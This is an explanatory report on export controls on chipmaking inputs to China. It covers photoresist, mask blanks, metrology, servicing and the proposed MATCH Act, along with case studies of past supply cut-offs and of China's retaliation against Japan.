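| Overlay | Accuracy of 0.5 nm or better, if the tool is designed to work inside a track or can switch measurement wavelengths in under 25 milliseconds |
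| Wafer shape | Stand-alone tools that measure a wafer before exposure to improve overlay or focus in immersion or EUV scanners |
| Patterned-wafer inspection | Tools for 300 mm wafers that detect defects of 21 nm or less, and use ultraviolet light or an advanced electron beam |
| Film thickness and optical shape | Tools for 300 mm wafers with software for measuring non-planar transistors, such as those with fins |

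Any overlay tool good enough for SMIC's densest layers meets the accuracy limit, but it could still fall outside the entry if it had neither of the two extra features. CD-SEMs, the microscopes that measure line width, fit best under the older anti-terrorism entry 3B992. The US can still use the Entity List and the end-use rule to stop an American company from selling such tools to SMIC.

In April 2025 the Netherlands added some measuring and inspection equipment to its own list. That mostly affects ASML's overlay and electron-beam tools.

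### Tools made outside the US

The December 2024 rule has two foreign-product provisions. One covers a short list of sensitive equipment going to any customer in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The list includes EUV tracks, EUV pellicles, and tools that inspect EUV masks. The other covers a much longer list, including mask writers, overlay tools, and wafer inspection, but it applies only to companies that BIS has marked with "footnote 5" on the Entity List because of their links to advanced chipmaking.

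Under either provision, a foreign tool falls under US law if it meets any one of these tests:

- It is the direct product of certain US technology or software.
- The factory that made it relies on major equipment that is itself the product of such technology.
- It contains a part from such a factory.

The last test is easy to meet because BIS presumes that every chip has passed through at least one tool based on US technology. One ordinary chip in a machine's controller is therefore normally enough to bring the whole machine under US law.

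Neither provision covers resist, because both apply only to equipment with a 3B code. Even if BIS added it, the easiest test would not apply, because resist contains no chip. Masks and DUV blanks do have 3B codes, but the footnote 5 provision excludes them by name (ordinary masks and blanks, masks for listed chips, and ArF phase-shifting masks). It still covers EUV blanks and imprint templates.

BIS also made exceptions for allies. An annex to the regulations names 33 countries, including Japan, the Netherlands, Germany and Austria, whose exporters are mostly free of these provisions. South Korea, Taiwan and Israel are not among them. For sales to footnote 5 companies, the result is roughly this:

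| Who ships the tool | What needs a US licence |
|---|---|
| A Japanese or Dutch company, from its own country | Nothing under this provision |
| A South Korean company, from South Korea | 3B993 tools, unless South Korea has an equivalent control |
| A Taiwanese or Israeli company, from its own country | Nearly everything on the longer list |
| A Japanese or Dutch company, from a factory in Taiwan or Israel | 3B993 tools |

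Because of the exceptions, the US mostly leaves Japan and the Netherlands to control their own companies. The exceptions are also why Congress wants to change the law. BIS reviews applications case by case if a foreign product that needs no US licence does the same job as a controlled one. This gives suppliers outside the exempt countries a chance to compete.

A tool that has already reached a warehouse in China can still go to the fab it was meant for, because BIS does not count that move as a new transfer.

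### Servicing

Immersion scanners and mask writers regularly need parts, software and expert maintenance. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, KLA, Lam Research and Applied Materials may not service tools in Chinese fabs that make advanced chips. The Netherlands and Japan still let their companies service them, even machines the companies can no longer sell there. ASML engineers can therefore help maintain the scanners that SMIC uses for its 7 nm-class chips.

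The difference limits the effect of the US ban. A fab without KLA's help may have trouble with its overlay tools, but the manufacturer can still fully support the scanners those tools measure.

### Subsidiaries of listed companies

The Entity List names companies, and for years a legally separate subsidiary could buy goods that its parent could not. In September 2025 BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extends the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed parties hold a combined stake of 50% or more. In an example from the National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule* (2026), stakes of 30% and 20% held by two listed companies would be enough.

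The rule is based on ownership, so a toolmaker would not fall under it just because it had taken over a listed company's engineers, as Aishengna did with SMEE's. A company that met the ownership threshold would also be subject to the foreign-product rules that apply to its owner, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026). An exporter that knows a listed company has a stake in a company, but not how large the stake is, must find out or apply for a licence.

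The rule was not in force in early December 2026. The US suspended it in November 2025 in return for China suspending its export restrictions on rare earths. BIS has since extended the suspension through 10 January 2027 to match the US-China trade truce, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). The law firm notes that BIS kept the rule's text in place and can reinstate the rule without further notice.

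### The MATCH Act

Members of Congress introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in April 2026 to align allied export controls with American ones. Supporters quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026) argue that Chinese companies buy equipment for older fabs and later move it to advanced ones.

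By early December 2026, the last congressional leader whose approval the MATCH Act needed had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not yet released or passed the final version of that bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century, so the MATCH Act had a good chance of becoming law.

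The bill has changed since April. Early versions would have barred companies like ASML from servicing restricted tools, but Eastland reports that they will now need US permission. According to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion piece by Amuse on X opposing the bill, the Senate version gave officials 150 days to act and allowed a delay of up to 90 more. The House version allowed 240 days and a delay of up to 60.

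The June House text, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Baumgartner, 2026), is the best guide to how the law might treat materials. Eastland's sources said the bill changed little in the final negotiations, but even a small change in wording could affect that treatment. The text has two main controls.

One of the bill's controls would apply countrywide to "key chokepoint" equipment, which includes, at a minimum, everything in entries 3B001 and 3B002 and nearly all immersion scanners. The current US entries for scanners depend on both overlay and resolution. The bill drops the overlay condition and keeps a resolution limit of 45 nm, calculated as 0.25 × 193 / NA for ArF light. This would control any ArF scanner with an NA of about 1.07 or more, so an immersion scanner at 1.35 would need a licence and a dry one at 0.93 would not. The control would also cover EUV blanks, EUV pellicles,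 ArF phase-shifting masks and some imprint templates, because they appear in 3B001. It would not cover resist or DUV blanks.

The other control could reach much further. It would stop the supply of every "applicable item" to key Chinese facilities, which include fabs making advanced chips, certain companies already under US restrictions, and all Chinese makers of chipmaking equipment. Existing foreign-owned fabs in China are exempt. An applicable item is anything that "is or can be made subject" to US export regulations. The definition does not mention equipment. It includes goods from foreign plants whose major components are products of US technology, and goods with any controlled US content.

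American resist clearly meets that definition. Japanese resist probably could too, if the plant that makes it relies on American-designed reactors, purification systems or analytical instruments. Because resist contains no chips, the Commerce Department would have to show that the plant relies on such equipment. The same is true of DUV blanks, although the Japanese machines that coat and polish them might contain enough US technology to make the case easier.

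Japan would get a chance to act before the US did. The June text requires US officials to ask allied countries to impose their own licence requirements on all applicable items going to key facilities, with a presumption of denial. If Japan declined, the US would have to impose the ban itself. Read literally, the text would require a ban on materials wherever the US could establish jurisdiction. But it doesn't mention resist or blanks, and the sponsors have talked almost entirely about machines, so the Commerce Department might choose a narrower reading.

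The June text would expire after five years, so ChinaTalk overstates its permanence in describing the controls as almost impossible for a future administration to reverse.

Allied governments object to being forced into export controls. The EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said allies should discuss and agree on controls instead of imposing them on each other, according to Digi24's *Europa, în fața unui nou conflict comercial cu SUA*. Senator Pete Ricketts, the bill's main Senate sponsor, refused to soften it for European industry. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, planned to raise the bill with President Trump at the G20 summit in mid-December.

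### Should governments control materials?

The main argument for controlling resist is that it would affect machines China already owns. Chinese fabs have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023, according to an estimate in Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised* (2026). A ban on selling new scanners doesn't affect these machines, but they need a constant supply of fresh resist, which fabs cannot stockpile for long.

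Ending resist sales to China would also cost suppliers less than ending machine sales. The whole Chinese market for ArF resist was worth 3.5 billion yuan, or about $490 million, in 2025, while ASML expects about 20% of its much larger revenue to come from China this year. Few companies make advanced resist, so governments would have few sellers to supervise.

Supervising the buyers would be harder. A scanner has a serial number and stays in one building for years, but a distributor can send a few bottles of resist to another address. SMIC makes both mature and advanced chips, so it could order resist for one fab and use it in another. Suppliers would have some warning, because an advanced process uses far more immersion resist per wafer and suppliers' engineers often help tune the resist. Still, a rule that allowed sales to mature fabs would depend on honest customers or regular inspections.

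A ban on all sales would be easier to enforce and would do much more damage. Hindustan Times reports that China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28 nm chips, which go into cars and consumer electronics. Those chips also need ArF immersion resist. A shortage would hit foreign car makers as well as Chinese AI companies.

Controls on resist would also have to cover its ingredients. Otherwise Chinese companies could import more resin and photoacid generators and mix the resist themselves. But a government would have to decide which of many speciality chemicals mattered, and some have other uses.

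The most serious objection to a ban is that it would help Chinese resist makers in the long run. Their biggest problem is persuading fabs to qualify a new product when a proven Japanese one is available, and a ban would remove the Japanese option. Hindustan Times makes a similar argument about machines and cites an estimate by the broker Bernstein that local toolmakers' share of Chinese sales rose from under 10% in 2021 to over 25% in 2026. Export controls are only one possible cause, since China has also subsidised its toolmakers and told fabs to buy from them. But the argument is stronger for resist, because fabs have had less reason to change supplier.

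The article also quotes a pseudonymous lithography expert who warns that a ban on servicing could push ASML's local staff and machines to Aishengna. A ban on resist would carry less of that risk, since Japanese companies keep most of their formulas and production in Japan.

The case for controlling DUV blanks is weaker, because mask shops could stockpile several years' supply and fabs could keep using their existing masks.

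A US ban on materials would achieve little unless Japan joined, because American companies have less than 15% of the resist market and already need a licence to sell to SMIC. A joint ban on ArF immersion resist and its resins for advanced fabs would probably reduce China's output of advanced chips sooner than any further restriction on new machines. Japan would bear most of the lost sales and the risk of Chinese retaliation, so it would need a stronger reason to agree than US pressure.

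### The inputs compared

In this table, "countrywide" means the seller needs a licence for any customer in China. "By customer" means whether the seller needs one depends on who the buyer is or what the fab makes. The entries describe the law in early December 2026, before any change from the MATCH Act.

| Input | Main supplier countries | Legal control | Strongest domestic substitute | Remaining gap |
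|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArF resist | Japan, US | By customer, for US goods only | Nata's ArF resist | Under 1% of the Chinese market |
| EUV resist | Japan | Countrywide | University research | No commercial product |
| DUV blanks | Japan | By customer, for US goods only | Zhongke Zhuoer and other local makers | About 2% of demand, with more defects |
| EUV blanks | Japan | Countrywide | None | The whole product |
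| Advanced masks | Japan, US | Countrywide for EUV and most ArF phase-shifting masks | SMIC's own mask shop | Independent shops are at about 90 nm |
| Imprint templates | Japan | Countrywide, if for listed chips | None shown for advanced chips | Writing and inspecting masters |
| Mask writers | Japan, Austria | Countrywide | Xizhi, a research machine | No fast production writer |
| Mask inspection | Japan, US | Countrywide for EUV; by customer for US-made DUV tools | Laboratory optics for EUV | A compact light source and a fast tool |
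| EUV pellicles | Japan | Countrywide | None documented | The whole product |
| Tracks | Japan | Countrywide for EUV; DUV tracks not listed | Kingsemi | Proof on the most advanced layers |
| Correction software | US | Countrywide for EUV; by customer for DUV | Dongfang Jingyuan, Yuwei | No proven use in advanced production |
| Overlay metrology | US, Netherlands | By customer under US law; Dutch licence for some tools | Skyverse | Accuracy and chip generation not published |
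| Wafer inspection | US, Netherlands | By customer under US law; Dutch licence for some tools | Jingce | Acceptance at 14 nm and below |
| Servicing | US, Netherlands, Japan | US companies barred from advanced fabs without a licence; Dutch and Japanese companies allowed | The fabs' own engineers | Foreign parts and experience |

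## What has happened when an input was cut off?

No cut-off on record has closed an established advanced fab. Japan's 2019 controls delayed some South Korean resist shipments by about five weeks, and the US halt on chip-design software in 2025 ended after about six weeks. The Japanese resist embargo that Chinese media have reported since late 2025 does not appear in customs data. Russia has lost far more inputs since 2022, but it had no advanced fab. The clearest failure is Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese memory maker that lost its American engineers in 2018, before it learned to run its new plant.

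### How fast each loss would bite

Resist would run out first. One estimate, noted earlier, gives high-end resist a shelf life of three to six months, while a columnist quoted by Asia Times says six to twelve. Either figure limits how much a fab can usefully store. A fab that uses 100 litres a month of a resist that keeps for six months can use at most 600 litres before it expires, and less in practice because shipping and testing take up some of that time. A fab running short could retest old resist and use it on coarse layers, but few engineers would risk it on the finest ones.

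Masks last much longer than imprint templates. If each mask lasts for 100,000 wafers, a fab making a chip on 5,000 wafers a month could use the same masks for 20 months. Imprint templates would last from two hours to a little over three days of continuous printing, depending on whether the estimate uses figures from Canon's customers or Canon's own tests.

Software keeps working until the licence expires, and suppliers typically sell licences for about three years.

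Machines decline more gradually because their parts wear out at different rates. The laser in an ArF immersion scanner fires about 6,000 pulses a second, or about 63 billion a year if it fires for a third of each day. Laser makers rate the gas-filled chamber that produces the light for tens of billions of pulses, so the fab needs a new chamber roughly once a year, as well as fresh gas and optics. ASML does not publish how long a scanner holds its overlay without the company's help.

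| Input | Roughly how long a fab could continue | What it loses first |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced resist | 3–12 months, if fully stocked | Every layer that needs that resist |
| DUV masks | Months to years, depending on volume | High-volume designs |
| Imprint templates | 2–80 hours of printing each | All imprinted layers |
| Correction software | Up to about 3 years | New designs and process changes |
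| Scanner laser chamber | About a year | The scanner, unless the fab has spares |

### When the service engineers leave

In October 2018 the US put Fujian Jinhua on the Entity List over alleged theft of trade secrets from Micron. American toolmakers withdrew their staff, and Jinhua's Taiwanese partner, UMC, stopped working on the project. Jinhua had barely started trial production, and its plans to make DRAM collapsed within months. It lost its partner and its suppliers at the same time, so the case does not show what the loss of servicing would have done by itself.

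YMTC is a useful but limited comparison, because its 3D NAND flash stacks memory cells vertically and so depends more on etching deep holes than on printing fine lines. KLA and Lam Research pulled their engineers out of its Wuhan plant in October 2022, and the US put the company on the Entity List two months later. By then YMTC had a working process and a trained workforce. By August 2026 it had passed Japan's Kioxia to become the world's third-largest maker of NAND flash, according to Toyo Keizai Online.

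For logic chips, the best evidence comes from SMIC, which introduced both its N+2 and N+3 processes after American engineers left its advanced fabs in 2022. But ASML and the Japanese toolmakers could still service their machines there, so SMIC's record doesn't show what would happen if they left too.

### Japan's controls on South Korea

On 4 July 2019, Japan began requiring a separate licence for each shipment to South Korea of photoresist, hydrogen fluoride (which fabs use for etching and cleaning) or fluorinated polyimide (a film for flexible displays). Each licence review could take up to 90 days. The requirement came during a dispute over compensation for Koreans forced to work for Japanese companies in the Second World War.

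Japan's controls covered less resist than most accounts suggest. They applied only to types already on its control list, which, like the US list, leaves out ArF and KrF resist. Samsung and SK Hynix therefore kept receiving the resist they used for nearly all their memory chips. The controls restricted EUV resist, which Samsung had only recently begun to use in production.

Japan approved the first shipment of EUV resist to Samsung in early August, about five weeks after the controls began, and another later that month. Samsung also bought resist from Belgium, where JSR had a joint venture with the research centre imec. That December, Japan made it easier for established trading partners to get resist licences. It lifted the controls on all three materials in March 2023.

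愛傳媒 claims that Samsung, SK Hynix and LG used up their stocks within three months. None of them reported stopping a production line for lack of these materials, so if the claim is true, they found replacements in time.

South Korea had more success in replacing hydrogen fluoride than resist. Its imports of Japanese hydrogen fluoride fell by more than four-fifths between 2018 and 2020, as Korean companies such as Soulbrain and SK Materials learned to purify it themselves. Hydrogen fluoride is a single compound, so a new supplier's main task is to reach the required purity. Resist is harder to replace because it is a mixture that each fab has tuned to its own process. Japan's share of South Korea's resist imports fell from about 93% in 2018 to under 80% in 2022, but part of that decline came from South Korea buying more from a Belgian plant that Japan's JSR partly owned.

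Japan delayed licences but kept granting them, so nobody found out how long Samsung could have run its EUV lines without Japanese resist. Samsung also had options that SMIC might not have. It could buy from any other country, and it could use its memory business, the world's largest, to attract new suppliers. Yet Japanese companies still dominate the EUV resist market.

### Six weeks without new design software

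On 23 May 2025 the US Commerce Department told Cadence, one of the three main suppliers of chip-design software, that it needed a licence to sell to customers in China. Siemens received similar instructions, and Synopsys got its letter on 29 May. Synopsys told its staff in China to stop sales and services and take no new orders. The department withdrew the requirement on 2 July, as part of a deal in which China agreed to speed up exports of rare earths.

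The halt was too short to show how dependent customers were. If three-year licences expire evenly over time, only about 4% of them would have run out in those 40 days. Customers with valid licences could keep designing with their installed programs, though without the usual support. No Chinese chipmaker is known to have missed a production target because of the halt.

Synopsys had the clearest loss. Its revenue from ready-made circuit designs fell by about 8% in the quarter to July, which the company blamed partly on the restrictions in China and partly on problems with a large customer elsewhere.

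The episode is also an imperfect test of cutting off mask-correction software. Cadence's letter listed the general entries for design software, 3D991 and 3E991, but not the separate entry for DUV mask correction. Synopsys seems to have stopped selling its mask-correction program because it halted all sales.

### Did Japan stop selling resist to China?

Around 18 November 2025, posts on Chinese social media began claiming that Canon, Nikon and Mitsubishi Chemical had stopped shipping resist. Less than two weeks earlier, the Japanese prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, had angered Beijing by suggesting that Japan might respond militarily to a Chinese attack on Taiwan. Asia Times pointed out that Canon and Nikon make lithography machines, not resist, and that Mitsubishi Chemical supplies only a raw material for it. It also suspected that stock speculators were behind the posts. Between 19 and 24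 November, shares in Guofeng New Materials rose 46.5% and those in Nata Opto-electronic rose 11.1%.

Other outlets repeated the claim with more certainty. Asia Times had called the claims unverified, but on 1 December Asia Business Daily's *"The Worst-Case Scenario China Feared"... Japan Halts Photoresist Shipments* cited it as the source for a complete suspension and said insiders considered the suspension settled.

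A real shortage may have been behind the rumour. TrendForce cited industry sources who suggested that Shin-Etsu had too little capacity for KrF resist and had rationed supply to its smaller Chinese customers. That would be a commercial decision about an older product, not an embargo on advanced resist.

A more specific version spread in June 2026. On 14 June a post in the Eastmoney stock forum's section on the resist maker Dinglong said that supplies were about to run out. Eight days later an article on the Chinese portal NetEase claimed that Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, JSR, Shin-Etsu and Fujifilm had stopped taking new orders for ArF and EUV resist. It put China's first-quarter resist imports from Japan at 111.3 tonnes, down about 95% from 2,200 tonnes a year earlier. Asia Times found no confirmation from the companies or the Japanese government.

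虎嗅网 checked the numbers against Chinese customs data:

| 2026 | Rumoured imports from Japan (tonnes) | Customs data (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| January | 69.2 | 1,622 |
| February | 0 | 1,495 |
| March | 42.1 | 1,958 |
| April | 40–50 for April and May together | 1,910 |
| May | (included in April) | 1,939 |

Customs recorded 5,075 tonnes in the first quarter, about 46 times the rumoured amount. For January to May, 愛傳媒 gives 21,100 tonnes and 虎嗅网 gives 8,924. One may have used a broader category or included other countries. Neither found a fall, so the 95% claim is wrong, at least for resist as a whole.

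But the customs data cannot rule out a halt in shipments of the advanced types, because they don't list ArF resist separately. At an assumed 5,000 yuan a kilogram, the 3.5 billion yuan Chinese market for ArF resist comes to 700 tonnes a year, or less than 60 a month. Imports of all resist rose by 463 tonnes between February and March alone, so a complete stop in ArF shipments would be hard to see in the monthly total.

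SMIC's needs are smaller still. If all of China's 7 and 5 nm-class fabs together process 20,000 wafers a month, with 35 layers of immersion resist on each wafer and 1.5 millilitres per coat, they use about 1,050 litres a month, or roughly one tonne.

Chip production is a better test. If Japan had stopped selling ArF resist in November 2025, fabs with a six-month supply would have run short by May 2026. Instead, SMIC reported record revenue for the second quarter and raised its prices. This makes a complete halt since 2025 very unlikely. It is weaker evidence about the June claim, because any effect on output would have come later in the year.

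A real shortage that spring left much clearer evidence. War in the Middle East cut supplies of naphtha, the oil product from which Japanese companies make PGME and PGMEA, two resist solvents. Six of Japan's 12 naphtha crackers reduced output, PGMEA prices rose by 40–50%, and suppliers warned Samsung and SK Hynix, according to 鉅亨網's *石腦油斷供引爆連鎖反應* (2026). No similar customer notices or price figures have appeared for the supposed embargo on China.

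A slower, partial restriction remains possible. In November 2026 Báo Mới reported that Japan had changed its export rules a year earlier, so that each sale of ArF or EUV resist needs a licence and a review can take 90 days instead of 30. 愛傳媒 had published the same claim in July. EUV resist already needed a licence, as the Korean dispute showed, so the licence requirement would be new only for ArF. But Japan's chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, said in December 2025 that he knew of no such change to trade controls, according to a Reuters report that 自由財經 cites. 虎嗅网 also found that Japan had left resist out of its recent rounds of chip controls. A change to the export order would be a public legal act, so Kihara's denial deserves more weight than the reports of a change.

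Some analysts describe resist as a threat Japan has not yet used. Minoru Nogimori of the Japan Research Institute called chipmaking equipment and chemicals "important cards" in The Star's *As Beijing targets Tokyo over Takaichi’s Taiwan remarks* (2026).

The only figure for the effect of a real halt on SMIC comes from a pseudonymous columnist, who wrote that SMIC's "efficiency" fell by 20% when Shin-Etsu paused deliveries in 2021. He did not say what efficiency meant, how long the pause lasted or which fabs it affected, so the figure is of little use for predicting what a halt would do to N+3.

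### Russia since 2022

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the US, the EU, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan restricted sales of chips, chipmaking tools and materials to Russia. TSMC stopped making processors for the Russian designers Baikal Electronics and MCST, some of them on its 28 and 16 nm processes. The best domestic alternative was Mikron, near Moscow, whose most advanced process in volume production was around 90 nm.

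Russia adapted mainly by buying finished chips through other countries, including China, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. For many Russian buyers, this was easier than rebuilding a chip industry. The Kyiv School of Economics estimated that Russia's imports of goods with battlefield uses, many of them electronics, were only about 10% below their pre-invasion level in the first ten months of 2023.

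Chipmaking in Russia has progressed slowly. Baikal tried packaging its remaining processors there, and the newspaper Vedomosti reported in 2024 that more than half of them were faulty. The packaging equipment needed adjusting and the workers lacked experience, which are much the same problems that slow down a new fab.

Russia's lithography programme is even further behind. In 2025 the Zelenograd Nanotechnology Centre, working with the Belarusian company Planar, completed a scanner for 350 nm features, which leading chipmakers reached in about 1995. A 130 nm machine was due in 2026. The Institute for Physics of Microstructures has a separate plan for EUV machines that use 11.2 nm light, with the most advanced versions arriving between 2033 and 2036. The institute has expertise in EUV mirrors, but the machines are still only planned, and Russia has no large chipmaker to test them.

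Russia's chip factories also need nearly everything else. In 2024 Tom's Hardware reported a government plan to spend 240 billion roubles (about $2.5 billion) by 2030 on replacing foreign chipmaking tools and materials. At the time, Russia could make only about 12% of the types of tool its factories used.

Russia is a poor model for China. It has a tiny domestic chip market and few toolmakers, and it was decades behind before the sanctions began. Its experience does suggest that money and good physics are not enough without a fab that buys the new machines and reports their faults, and China has many such fabs.

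### Ways round a cut-off

Most ways of evading a cut-off work better for a machine than for a chemical that expires.

| Method | Resist | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Stockpiling | Buys months | Buys years, if the stock includes parts |
| Buying through other countries | Possible in small amounts, but has to continue indefinitely | One success can supply a fab for years |
| Used equipment | No equivalent | Works well for older tools |
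| Hiring engineers | Helps with formulas, less with ingredients | Helps with repair, tuning and design |
| Guaranteed buyers for domestic suppliers | Works slowly, because each fab must qualify the product | Works slowly, but fabs can start with easier steps |

Chinese companies stockpiled scanners before the Dutch controls tightened. China accounted for almost half of ASML's system sales in the first half of 2024, but only 19% in the first quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce. Stockpiling explains part of that fall, and domestic competition explains some of the rest. Sales of wafer-processing tools to China by Tokyo Electron, Screen and Kokusai Electric also fell by nearly 20% in their last financial year.

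Resist is harder to smuggle than its small volume suggests. One tonne a month would fit in a van, and a distributor in a third country could order it under another fab's name. But resist has to stay cold, and a fab needs to know that nobody has opened or mislabelled a bottle. If a batch behaved oddly, the fab would also want help from the maker's engineers, and asking for it would reveal the scheme. A smuggler would have to bring in more resist every few months, while a smuggled machine has to cross the border only once.

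Russia has used third countries to keep old machines running. The Dutch newspaper Trouw reported that parts for ASML's PAS 5500 scanners, a line from the 1990s, had reached Russian companies through Chinese dealers. This works because many of these scanners are still in use and their parts are sold second-hand. Immersion scanners are newer and ASML controls their parts more tightly, so a banned Chinese fab would probably have to take spares from its own machines.

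Engineers can carry knowledge across borders, though at some risk. In 2025 a Dutch court sentenced a Russian engineer who had worked at ASML and NXP to three years in prison for passing on chipmaking information. An experienced resist chemist can save a company many failed experiments, but the company still needs pure resin and photoacid generators every month.

A guaranteed buyer helps a supplier most in the long run, because the supplier needs a fab's production line to find its product's faults. China's quota for domestic equipment already gives toolmakers guaranteed buyers. For resist, Shanghai and other local governments cover at least 10% of the cost when a fab buys a domestic product, according to 愛傳媒, and officials consider the use of Chinese materials when they approve fab projects. A 10% subsidy is small compared with the cost of a ruined wafer, so it probably helps most with older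 resists, which Chinese companies already make well.

Japanese suppliers face the same delay when they change their own ingredients. During the naphtha shortage they considered buying solvents from South Korea or China, but TrendForce reports that customers would have had to approve the change. 鉅亨網 reports that approval takes about a year. If a fab needs a year to approve a new solvent source for a resist it already uses, it will not switch to a different resist before a six-month stock runs out.

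### How China has retaliated

On 6 January 2026 China banned exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to Japanese military users and for any purpose that would strengthen Japan's military. The ban based on purpose is broad enough to stop a sale to a civilian company whose products might have a military use. The rules also apply to companies in other countries that pass Chinese goods on to Japan, with fines of up to ten times the illegal turnover, according to Greenberg Traurig's *China Imposes Escalated Export Controls on Dual-Use Items to Japan*.

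China then banned dual-use exports to 40 named Japanese organisations and put another 40 on a watch list, which means closer checks on how they use the goods. It named them in two rounds, in February and June. Both lists were still in place in December, according to Anli Partners' *Compliance For Exports Of Dual-Use Items To Japan* (2026).

A vague export rule can stop more trade than its wording requires. Chinese officials said ordinary civilian trade would not be affected, but did not explain which goods counted as civilian, according to The Japan News' *China’s Export Ban to Japan Won’t Affect Goods for Civilian Use* (2026). Many exporters responded by avoiding rare-earth sales to Japan altogether, Jiji Press' *China's Tighter Export Controls May Be Aimed at Stabilizing Trade* reported.

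These restrictions show up in customs data, unlike the supposed resist embargo. China's exports of seven controlled rare earths to Japan fell 51% in the first half of 2026, compared with 16% worldwide, according to The Standard's *China's rare earth exports to Japan plunge 51pc for first half*.

Yttrium matters most to toolmakers, who use it in coatings that protect parts of chipmaking machines. China sent Japan 18 tonnes in the first nine months of 2026, down from 887 a year earlier, while its exports to Germany and South Korea rose (世界新聞網's *中對日本的釔出口大跌98% 日企憂庫存耗盡影響供應鏈*). In October the Financial Times reported that Japan's stocks would run out within months. Kihara denied this, but one large Japanese maker of electronic parts said it was relying on its stocks to keep producing. A lasting shortage could also hurt Chinese fabs, which buy Japanese etching machines and need spare parts for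 them.

The tungsten cut-off has gone further. China has exported almost no tungsten to Japan since January, and Japan's two producers of tungsten hexafluoride, a gas that fabs use to deposit tungsten, are shutting down. Sinolytics estimates that the closures will remove about a quarter of the world's supply of the gas. Chipmakers in countries outside the dispute would have to compete for the rest.

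Gallium has been less predictable. In June, *China resumes gallium exports to Japan after 4-month suspension* (Nurmamat, 2026) reported that exports had resumed after a four-month pause. But Chinese customs recorded no gallium exports to Japan for June, according to Hindustan Times' *How Japan PM's Taiwan remarks sparked a year-long rift with China*.

China has also taxed a Japanese chemical that its own fabs buy. Since 8 September 2026, importers of Japanese dichlorosilane, a gas used to form silicon films, have had to pay deposits of 80.8% or 99.2%, depending on the producer. The measure is provisional while an anti-dumping investigation continues, and Japan has protested (ABC News' *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against exports*, 2026). China could target this gas with little risk to its own supply because imports from Japan were worth only $2.6 million in July, about a third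 of the total, and South Korea was already the largest supplier (The Straits Times' *China hits Japan with anti-dumping measures on chip chemical*).

The higher rate applies to Shin-Etsu, which also makes resist, mask blanks and rare-earth magnets. China has no obvious way to cut off Shin-Etsu's resist business, and no report links China's controls to a shortage of resist ingredients. But China can hurt the company's other businesses, which gives Shin-Etsu a reason to oppose a Japanese resist ban.

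Cutting off an input also weakens the leverage of the country that does it. RSIS's *From “Apprentice” to Practitioner* (2026) argues that each restriction shows other countries where they are vulnerable and pushes them to find new suppliers. Japan looked for new supplies after China briefly stopped rare-earth exports in 2010, and Shin-Etsu opened a recycling plant in Vietnam. Business Recorder reports that the company is now planning its first new rare-earth refinery since 2008.
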